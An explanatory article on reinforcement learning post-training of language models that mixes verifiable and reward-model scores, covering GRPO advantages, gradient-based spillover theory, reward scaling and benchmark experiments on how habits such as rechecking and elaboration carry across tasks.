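# Behavioral spillover when one reinforcement learning run mixes verifiable and judged rewards

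## Two kinds of reward in one training run

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. The model answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and an update adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

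On a math problem or a programming task, a program can score the response by checking the answer. A request for advice or a short story has no correct answer to check against, so developers use a second model trained to rate responses. Some training runs use both kinds of score, sometimes in the same batch of prompts. Both change the same parameters, so a habit that raises scores on math problems might also appear when the model gives advice, or the other way round.

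### From a prompt to a score

In the vocabulary of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), the model is a *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and through these to every possible response. A *sampled response* is one draw from that distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The reward is usually given once, for the finished response.

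Training of this kind can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces already. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing a particular movie quote and gave no reward for near misses. A model that produced the quote in 3.5% of samples before training produced it in 99.9% afterwards, while a model that started at 0% stayed there. Likewise, a reward should be able to reinforce a habit only if the policy already shows it sometimes.

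*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a standard math test problem that asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). This problem has a checkable answer, 3√13, and the prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a marked box. If the policy samples four responses, a program finds the boxed answer in each and compares it with the stored one.

- The first response squares the differences, adds 36 and 81, and boxes 3√13. Reward 1.
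- The second drops a minus sign, adds 36 and 9, and boxes 3√5. Reward 0.
- The third boxes 3√13 after two false starts and a page of rechecking. Reward 1, the same as the first.
- The fourth has sound working but never boxes an answer. Reward 0.

A *verifiable reward* is a score from a rule or program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a reference answer or running unit tests on code. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

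Now suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My friend wants me in her wedding and I can't afford it. How do I tell her?" This prompt has no reference answer. A *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences between responses, takes in the prompt and the whole response and returns a single number. It might give 14 to a warm reply that includes a draft message, 11 to the same advice at greater length, 10 to two plain sentences, and 5 to a lecture on budgeting. Some developers use a language model as the judge instead. Both kinds of score are *judged rewards*.

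In one borderline case, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to compare final answers on science and business questions with a reference. The scorer is learned, but it only checks for a match, so its score belongs with the verifiable rewards.

### From a score to an update

A raw reward of 1 says little on its own. If every response to an easy question earns 1, none of them deserves special reinforcement. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular fix, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The standard form also divides by the spread:

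**advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

The four math responses earned 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the two correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. The wedding responses earned 14, 11, 10 and 5, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. Their advantages are about +1.2, +0.3, 0 and −1.5. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

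GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and *VERPO* (2026) describes this step explicitly for its own variant. The third math response therefore gets +1 on its false starts and its page of rechecking as well as on its arithmetic. If responses that recheck are right more often, training will reinforce the habit of rechecking, even though the run has no reward for it.

The formula also lets a 0-or-1 score and a score of 14 share a batch, because dividing by the spread of the scores removes the units. Reward scale and prompts on which every response gets the same score still shift the balance between the two kinds of reward, but how they do so is a theoretical question.

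### Mixed, sequential and separate training

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, describe each domain as a set of prompts paired with a reward function. They score math with a correctness check and chat with a reward model. A *mixed run* uses both pairs in every batch.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes training steps with 32 questions and 16 sampled responses to each, or 512 responses in total. A half-and-half batch of that size would hold 16 math questions and 16 chat prompts. A dispatcher sends each response to the scorer for its task. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a document-reading model whose tasks all have verifiable rewards, calls this component a reward router. The advantage formula runs within each group of 16, so it compares a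 math response only with other responses to the same question. One update, computed from all 512 responses, then changes the model's single set of parameters.

*Sequential training* uses the same two pairs one after the other. For example, the model finishes training on math, and chat training starts from the resulting model. No update involves a tradeoff between the two rewards, but the second stage starts with the habits learned in the first and can gradually undo them. The order of the stages becomes a variable, as do smaller choices such as whether to reset the reference model, the frozen copy used to limit drift. Cai and colleagues reset it between stages in their sequential runs but kept it fixed at the starting model in their mixed runs.

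In separate training, developers train one copy of the starting model on math and another on chat. They may later combine the two, for instance by averaging their parameters or by training a third model on the outputs of both. Until then, the math reward cannot affect the chat model, so that model is a natural point of comparison.

### Habits and skills

A *disposition* is a habit of response, such as writing at length or sounding certain, and a *skill* is the ability to get answers right. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a propensity, which is what a system tends to do, and a capability, which is what it can do. One of the 28 propensities in its battery is the tendency to answer like an expert without being one.

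Skях and habits need different statistical models. More skill never hurts, so the usual models of test-taking let the chance of success rise steadily with ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that this fails for habits, because too little or too much of a habit can spoil an answer. Their model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so that success is likely only between the limits. These limits differ by task, so a page of rechecking that suits a competition problem is too much for a birthday greeting.

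Benchmark scores blur the distinction between habit and skill, because a change in habit can move a score without any change in skill. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba, often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. When they forced its answers to open with "Let's solve this using Python," its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, from 36.8% to 15.2%. So neither a higher nor an unchanged chat score after math training shows whether a habit carried over. A loss of performance on one kind of task caused by training on another also needs its own name, *interference*, because it can occur without a change in any habit one would care about.

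Three habits come up again and again in what follows.

*Persistence* means continuing to work on a task: checking, backing up, trying another route. A verifiable reward reinforces persistence whenever persistence makes a correct answer more likely, and it does not penalize extra text within the length limit. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the best-known case, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained on rewards for correct answers and a simple format, with no constraint on the reasoning. Over training, its responses grew longer and began to include reflection and alternative approaches, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The responses were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, faults that a check of the final answer could not penalize. These results are evidence about habits, but only on the kind of task that was rewarded. A judged reward reinforces persistence only to the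 extent that it is visible in the text under review and the reward model has learned to score it highly.

*Elaboration* means adding sections, examples or caveats to the answer the user receives. Verifiable rewards don't measure it, but judged rewards may favor it, because people and the models that stand in for them can prefer longer responses. To reduce this risk, DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across its reward model's training data.

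*Confidence* here means how certain a response sounds, whatever the actual chance that it is right. If the correct answer is 3√13, an answer checker gives 1 to both "3√13" and "possibly 3√13, but I am not sure." It does, however, reward guessing more than declining to answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever *p* is above zero. The checker that Yin and colleagues used on their science and business questions gives 1 for a match, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.5 where it can extract no final answer, so even a wrong guess earns half a point more than abstaining. A reward model does respond to tone, but whether it gives higher scores to assurance or to candor about uncertainty depends on the preferences it was trained on.

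### Spillover as a difference between runs

Measuring a habit before and after a single training run can't show which feature of the training changed it, so the change can't be credited to the reward. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that after training on 363 long office tasks, a model did better on software tasks that the training had not included. The model also verified its work more and stayed on the goal more consistently. This looks very much like a habit carrying over from one domain to another, but the paper notes that establishing the cause will take controlled comparisons.

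*Spillover* is therefore a comparison between runs. For habits that verifiable rewards may carry into chat:

**spillover onto judged tasks = habit's rate on judged tasks after a mixed run − its rate on the same tasks after a run with the same judged training and no verifiable reward**

Giving a comparison run the same judged training as the mixed run takes some care. Yin and colleagues gave every run 5,000 prompts, so their mixed runs contain about half as many chat prompts as their chat-only run. Comparing the two would therefore mix the effect of adding math with the effect of removing chat. A neater comparison run keeps the mixed batch but gives every math response the same reward. All the math advantages are then zero, so the math half contributes nothing to the update (provided no other term in the objective acts on it), and the chat half is unchanged. Shao and colleagues confirmed this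 principle in an all-math run, where their model did not change under a constant reward of zero.

All numbers in this example are invented. The habit is rechecking, where a model re-examines its own conclusion while responding to a chat prompt. Researchers sample 1,000 responses to new chat prompts from each model and count how many include rechecking.

| Model | Reward on math prompts | Reward on chat prompts | Chat responses that recheck |
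|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | none | 10% |
| Judged-only run | none | reward model | 12% |
| Mixed run | correctness | reward model | 30% |
| Control run | random | reward model | 17% |

Spillover is 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would have given 20, because it would have attributed to the math reward the 2 points that chat training produces by itself. The sampling error on the difference is a little under 2 points, so random variation in which responses were sampled would not explain the spillover. Random variation between training runs might, and only repeated runs can show whether it does.

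### The control with random rewards

The mixed run differs from the judged-only run in two ways. It rewards correctness, and it also trains on math prompts, with their instructions, boxed answers and the step-by-step responses they elicit. To separate these effects, the control run keeps the math prompts but scores each math response at random, giving 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, the prompts and noisy updates account for 17 − 12 = 5 points, and the reward for correctness accounts for the remaining 30 − 17 = 13.

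Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the coin-toss reward carries no information about correctness if the toss is independent of the prompt, the response and the training so far. The proof compares two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Neither run uses its key, so the two match at every step. Correctness therefore did not cause any changes in the control run.

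A reward with no content can still change a model's habits substantially. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards alone, and the share of its math responses that reasoned in code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with true rewards. The researchers attribute these changes to clipping, a cap in GRPO on how far one update can move a token's probability, which they think favors behaviors the model already shows often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the accuracy gains to test problems that had leaked into the model's earlier training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too weak to explain the gains and points to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls it unresolved.

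Results from a random-reward control run can vary widely. Mao and colleagues started eight such runs from one version of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That version had just begun mid-training, a stage that follows the main pre-training and uses more carefully chosen text. It scored 13.5% on simple arithmetic before the runs. Four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain across all eight was 26.8 points. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that same gain. Prompt wording also mattered. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, some runs climbed from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. These are benchmark scores, but habits could easily be as unstable, and a single control run would then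 be weak evidence.

Clay and colleagues found that random rewards damaged more of a model's abilities when the prompts were more numerous and varied. When they gave random rewards to a version of OLMo 3 on 100 math prompts, its score on a grade-school math test fell from 86% to about 32%, but its general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three collapsed, and the model's choice of words became far more scattered. A control model in that state would show odd rates of every habit, so subtracting them would be uninformative. The control run here may be steadier because it keeps a real reward on its chat half, whereas every prompt in these experiments got random rewards. That is a guess, so researchers who use the control should check that the model still works before counting its habits.

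### The reverse direction

Judged rewards may equally leave their mark on math and code. The measure is the same with the roles exchanged:

**spillover onto verifiable tasks = habit's rate on verifiable tasks after a mixed run − its rate on the same tasks after a run with the same verifiable training and no judged reward**

A habit spilling over from chat might appear as praise for the user's question at the top of a math solution, or as three paragraphs of explanation around a one-line program. The control run for this direction keeps the true rewards on math and randomizes the rewards on chat. Coin-toss rewards would work, but shuffling the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt is better because it preserves the spread of the scores and removes only the link between score and response. The same mixed run can test spillover in both directions, so the full design needs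 five kinds of run: the mixed run, one run for each reward alone, and the two random controls. Each is repeated enough times to show how much runs differ by chance.

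## Theory: why training on one kind of task changes answers to another

All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so an update made for a math problem will usually also change the probabilities of answers to the wedding question. Calculus gives the size and direction of that change for one small update. This isn't enough to predict the outcome of a whole run, but it shows which quantities matter.

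### One update, two prompts

The model gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x). The gradient of log π(y|x), written g(x, y), contains one number for each parameter, the rate at which log π(y|x) rises as that parameter increases.

Suppose the model samples y in answer to x, and y earns advantage A. In its simplest form, the update moves the parameters along the gradient, in proportion to the advantage:

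**change in parameters = η × A × g(x, y)**

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. Now take a second prompt x′ and a possible response y′. For a small step, the change in log π(y′|x′) is close to the inner product of its own gradient with the parameter change (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Substituting the first formula gives

**change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η × A × ⟨g(x′, y′), g(x, y)⟩**

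with an error of order η². The reward for x′ does not appear anywhere. If the inner product is positive, reinforcing y also makes y′ more likely, whether or not any judge would approve of y′. If it is zero, y′ stays where it was, to first order.

Swapping the two responses doesn't change the inner product. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves this symmetry for one-step influence. At equal step size and advantage, a math response and a chat response therefore affect each other equally. If spillover is stronger in one direction, the cause must be something else, such as the advantages, how often the model samples each response, or how the gradients change over a run.

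Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a version of this formula for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses without a reward. They first illustrate it with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training the network on a 4 also raises the probability it gives the label "4" for a similar-looking 9, but barely changes its output for digits that look different.

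They then fine-tuned small language models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response. Rephrasings of a training answer became more likely at first, though the model had never trained on them, then less likely as the training answer itself took up more of the probability. Random rearrangements of the answer's words only became less likely. Preferred answers to *other* training questions kept becoming more likely as responses to a question they did not fit, which Ren and Sutherland offer as an explanation for some hallucinations. The experiments measured response probabilities rather than benchmark scores or habits, but this last result is close to spillover because what the model learned to write after one prompt became more likely after another.

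The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too. Two long answers with section headings and a "let me double-check" share many of these terms, even if one is about trigonometry and the other about wedding etiquette. This suggests that habits of style should carry over more readily than facts, but that is an inference from the formula. Ren and Sutherland did not test style separately from content.

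The effects of negative advantages are less predictable. They lower the probability of y, so the probability of other outputs must rise. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that most of the lost probability moves to the output that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. They also observed it in language models during direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the model's top-choice tokens rose from −113 to −63, while most other responses became less likely. The effect is strongest when the penalized response was already unlikely. GRPO penalizes responses that the policy has just sampled, so the effect should be milder there. Even so, penalizing one habit may strengthen whichever habit is already dominant instead of the one the developer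 wanted.

Most of the published work on this account concerns supervised training, although *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points to an extension to GRPO. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to a real disposition, over-refusal (declining harmless requests), but only to the first token of the response. The proofs in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) hold only to first order, and some need a further assumption about how examples interact. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that studying individual updates misses the cumulative change in the policy. Ren and Sutherland partly answer this with their finding that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether that holds over a long reinforcement learning run. The formula is therefore best used to predict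 the direction in which a habit will shift, rather than the size of the shift.

### A toy model of elaboration

A model can still keep two habits separate if the prompts make clear which kind of task it has been given. A request to put the final answer in a box is a strong cue, and parameters that respond to this cue have little effect on a question about a wedding, which lacks it.

The smallest model with this property has three parameters. Let the chance of elaborating on task type d be

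**P(elaborate | d) = sigmoid(s + u_d)**

where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The parameter s acts on both task types, u_V acts only on tasks with verifiable rewards, and u_J acts only on tasks with judged rewards. All three start at 0, so the model elaborates half the time on everything.

Training now reinforces one elaborate response to a verifiable task, with advantage +1 and step size 0.1. The log-probability of elaborating on verifiable tasks has a gradient of 0.5 for s, 0.5 for u_V and 0 for u_J, so s and u_V each rise by 0.05. On judged tasks the gradient is 0.5 for s, 0 for u_V and 0.5 for u_J. The inner product of the two gradients is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.5 between two verifiable tasks. The formula predicts that the log-probability of elaborating will rise by 0.05 on verifiable tasks and 0.025 on judged ones. The exact increases are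 0.049 and 0.025.

If training keeps reinforcing elaboration only on verifiable tasks, s and u_V continue to rise together. When both reach 1, the model elaborates on sigmoid(2) = 88% of verifiable tasks and sigmoid(1) = 73% of judged tasks, without any contribution from the judge. Later changes depend on how the judge scores elaboration.

| Training | s | u_V | u_J | Elaborates on verifiable tasks | Elaborates on judged tasks |
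|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Verifiable tasks reward elaboration; judge is indifferent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| The same, then judged training alone penalizes it | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 82% | 50% |
| Reward and equal penalty together from the start | 0 | 2 | −2 | 88% | 12% |

An indifferent judge gives the same scores with and without elaboration, so it puts no pressure on s or u_J, and the rate stays at 73%. This seems the most worrying case for mixed runs, because the reward model's scores wouldn't reveal the problem. A penalty for drifting from the reference model could still pull the rate back. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that training with rule-based checkers doesn't need this penalty, and they leave it out.

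A judge that penalizes elaboration can undo the spillover by pushing u_J down. In sequential training it also pushes s down, so some of the habit disappears from verifiable tasks as well. In a mixed run with equal and opposite pressures, the two pushes on s cancel, and only the task-specific parameters change. The model then learns a separate, opposite habit for each task, even though the tasks push s in opposite directions throughout. Gradient conflict like that measured by Cai and colleagues between math and chat can therefore still end in good separation.

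A weaker penalty takes longer to reduce elaboration on judged tasks. Suppose training follows the gradient of the average reward, and the penalty is a quarter as strong as the reward on verifiable tasks. At first s rises faster than u_J falls, and elaboration on judged tasks climbs to about 59%. It declines only once elaboration is nearly universal on verifiable tasks and the gradient from those tasks has become small. If the penalty is at least half as strong as the reward, elaboration on judged tasks never climbs. A run that stops early can therefore show spillover that a longer run would have removed.

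The model also assumes that the shared parameter matters as much as the specific ones. If the shared input were three times as strong, 90% of each push on the log-odds would reach the other task type. If it were a third as strong, only 10% would. In a real model, the strength of the shared input presumably depends on how different the prompts look. For example, a chat prompt asking how to split the cost of a wedding among seven people is close to a math problem, so u_V might well act on it too.

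### Putting two rewards on one scale

In the toy model, the outcome depends on how strongly each reward influences training. Developers often specify this as a ratio of prompts, but the scale of the scores can change it a great deal.

In the first section's example, the math responses earned 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the wedding responses earned 14, 11, 10 and 5. If the trainer only subtracts each group's mean, the math advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, while the wedding advantages are +4, +1, 0 and −5. The average magnitude is 0.5 for the math responses and 2.5 for the wedding responses. A 1:1 batch would then weight the judged reward five times as heavily, simply because of the scale of the reward model's scores.

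Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the units, unless the two scores are added together first. *FLOORA* (2026) describes training a language model for architectural design on a reward-model score combined with verifiable rewards for geometry and function. The verifiable rewards ranged from 0 to 1, and the reward-model score was unbounded. Without normalization, the reward-model score grew far larger than the others, while geometric correctness and functional compliance stayed substantially worse. Moderate rescaling fixed this in all three repetitions. These results are reward scores on a single type of task, so they illustrate the effect of scale but are not evidence about habits.

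Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because it discards the size of the gaps between scores. If every gap in the wedding scores were 100 times smaller, the scores would be 10.04, 10.01, 10.00 and 9.95, but the advantages would still be +1.2, +0.3, 0 and −1.5. Four responses with nearly identical scores would move the model as much as four with very different scores.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. When the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and the division makes it as large as a real difference in quality. Dropping the division in chat training raised a Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, from 61.1%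 to 68.1%. On math with 0-or-1 rewards, the division made little difference. This evidence is again from benchmarks, but the same reasoning applies to habits. If a reward model gives a small, consistent bonus for length, that bonus can determine the ranking whenever the responses are otherwise equal, and the division then amplifies it.

Dividing by the standard deviation distorts 0-or-1 rewards less than fractional ones. In a group of eight responses with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is between 0.33 (one right or one wrong) and 0.5 (an even split). *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that division therefore changes the relative weight of such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. For fractional rewards, the factor can be much larger. In that paper, the reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item, and a hit on an item named by one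 person in 40 could receive the same advantage as a hit on an item named by all 40. The paper presents this as a worst case, and one of its models trained well despite it.

### Calibrated judge scores

Developers must therefore choose between dividing, which magnifies noise, and leaving the scores in arbitrary units. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) try to avoid both problems by turning the judge's score into a probability. If the judge gives 0.8 to many responses, about 80% of them should be correct. A gap of 0.2 between two scores then means the same on every prompt, so the update can use it without division.

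Ordinary reward-model scores are far from calibrated. When Agnihotri and Kapoor converted one model's raw scores to probabilities in the usual way, the results implied that 90% of responses were correct, but only 47% were. Their own judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer. It takes a problem and a response, without the reference answer, and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the answer options, then adjust it with two parameters. They fitted these parameters to 1,024 labeled responses from other models and froze them before training.

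They used this score to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on math with GRPO, subtracting the group mean from each reward but not dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% after training on random rewards. Average response length grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 with the calibrated judge and 1,049 with the answer key, but only to 863 with random rewards. A judged reward that tracks correctness closely enough seems to encourage reasoning about as long as a verifiable one does.

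The judge's probabilities were too high in some tests. When training used only problems that the model usually failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but 17% of the answers were correct. In a separate test on code, 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were right. All of the reinforcement learning was on math, so there is no result yet for a mixed run. Advice and fiction also have no correct answer to calibrate against. One could calibrate the judge to the probability that readers prefer a response, but a 0.8 chance of being preferred is not equivalent to a 0.8 chance of being correct, so someone would have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

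### The mixture the model actually trains on

Even with matched scales, a batch that is half math by count may not be half math in effect. A math prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong contributes nothing, because its advantages are zero. Reward models return finely graded numbers, so exact ties on chat prompts should be rare. If half the math prompts drop out of the first section's batch of 16 math and 16 chat prompts, 8 math prompts remain against 16 chat prompts, and the intended 1:1 mix becomes 1:2.

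Losses on this scale are common. A group gives no signal when its responses are all right or all wrong, which has probability p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of G responses that are each correct with probability p. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 math problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's training, 57% of groups were all right or all wrong. The share of unanimous groups also changes as the model learns. For groups of eight, it is under 1% at a solve rate of 50% but 66% at a solve rate of 95%. As a model masters its math problems, a mixed run should therefore drift toward the judged reward without anyone changing a setting, and the judge's preferences would influence shared habits more late in training than early on.

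The strength of the signal varies among the groups that give one. Bay and Yearick prove that if k of G responses are correct, the GRPO update equals √(k(G − k)) ÷ G times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong responses. With eight responses, this factor is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 when only one is right. Without the division by standard deviation, the factors are squared, to 0.25 and 0.11. The division therefore gives very hard and very easy problems more relative weight, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias, but evenly split groups still get the most weight.

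One way to correct for prompts that drop out is to oversample them from the start. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used 100,000 math prompts and 50,000 chat prompts in their mixed run because they expected to skip about half the math prompts. They trained with DPO, which uses only the ranking of the two responses in a pair, so the scale of the reward model's scores did not matter.

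The other way is to correct the mix during training. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, found that the share of prompts without signal varied widely among three kinds of puzzle. They argue that replacing such prompts with random draws tilts the batch toward tasks that rarely lose prompts, so their sampler keeps drawing until each task has its quota of useful prompts or it reaches a limit. Together with a rule that shifts weight toward lagging tasks, the sampler raised accuracy on the worst of nine tasks by 16 points over standard GRPO. All nine tasks had verifiable rewards, and the gain was in skill, but a mixed run could use the same sampler.

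Response length also affects the weights. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a push of −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001. Liu and colleagues point out that this favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. Some of the growth in length that people attribute to better reasoning may therefore come from how the loss is averaged. Researchers studying persistence have to rule this out before they attribute persistence to the reward.

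The alternative is to weight every token equally, as Cai and colleagues do, so that long responses count for more than short responses to the same prompt. Their formula averages within each prompt's group, which gives each prompt equal weight. If a trainer instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, a 3,000-token math response contributes ten times as many terms as a 300-token chat response, which shifts weight toward math.

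Even after correcting for all of this, the tasks would not influence training equally, because their gradients differ in size. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO on equal shares of several tasks, all with verifiable rewards. The squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for code as for competition-style math, and up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for harder math. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as long as the gradient for harder math, which has the same effect as making the step size for arithmetic up to 5.7 times as large.

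Code had the largest gradients of its group but among the smallest gains in reward, so larger gradients did not mean faster learning. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks in proportion to gradient size, the average accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the mixed set of tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the math set. Within a task, larger advantages coincided with larger gradients, but the differences between tasks could not be explained by advantages, rewards or length. The researchers conclude that the imbalance comes from the tasks themselves. In a mixed run, equal prompt counts and well-matched advantages therefore don't guarantee that the two rewards influence a shared habit equally. Researchers would have to measure the gradient from each half of the batch to know which reward is changing that habit.

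## Experiments that vary the prompts and the reward separately

A run with verifiable rewards usually differs from a run with judged rewards in both its scorer and its prompts. If one run produces a model that is better at conversation, either difference could be the reason. Yin and colleagues separated the two effects by training copies of one model on several sets of prompts and scoring the same prompts in different ways. Their results, like nearly all of those below, are benchmark scores, which are evidence about skills and interference but only indirectly about habits.

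### The same model with different prompts and rewards

Most of the runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had not yet trained as a chat assistant. Each run went through 5,000 prompts 15 times. The math prompts were competition problems. A second pool held questions from the web, mostly about science and engineering, with reference answers. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one from a teacher who wanted help with a science project.

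A rule checked the math answers, a small language model checked the web answers, and the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, could score answers from all three pools. Yin and colleagues could therefore train on the same 5,000 math problems, in the same order, once with a verifiable reward and once with a judged one.

Every run used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, and sampled one response per prompt instead of a group. In PPO, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward, and the advantage is the reward minus that prediction. Subtracting the prediction doesn't rescale the reward, so the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the runs that also used a verifier.

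In the run names, RLVR stands for a verifiable reward and RM for the reward model. AIME is a difficult American competition for high school students, and its column shows the average result across the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams.

| Run | Reward on math prompts | Reward on chat prompts | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
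| Math-RLVR | verifier | no chat prompts | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math-RM | reward model | no chat prompts | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Math-RLVR+Chat-RM | verifier | reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Math+Chat-RM | reward model | reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat-RM | no math prompts | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat-RM gained 7.6 points on MATH-500, nearly as much as Math-RLVR's 8.2, although it never used a reference answer and only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Math-RLVR had a clearer lead only on the harder AIME problems. The gains were also similar on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, where Math-RLVR gained 24.4 points and Chat-RM gained 23.8.

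Most of these gains came from fewer reasoning errors rather than from learning to put the answer in a box. Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on MATH-500 by cause. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20% in both Math-RLVR and Chat-RM. Only 1.8% of problems initially had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer.

On the chat benchmarks, both the reward and the prompts mattered. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were math problems and 12.7 points when they were web questions. This is probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reward model can score, while answers to a question about business or history can differ in many ways. Using more prompts did not make up for the lack of a reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier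 on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as Math-RLVR.

Yin and colleagues report that almost any of these rewards improves math, but only a judged reward on varied prompts improves conversation a great deal. They suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found a similarly small gap on math between training with a reward model and training with a verifier. Their Qwen3-4B-Base model scored 69.1 on MATH-500 after some supervised training. Training it further on 2,000 math problems raised the score to 80.2 with the reward model and 82.3 with the verifier. For OctoThinker-8B, the reward model gave the higher score, 62.3 against 60.1. But their reward model was specialized for math, so these results are weaker evidence that a general reward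 model for chat can also score math well.

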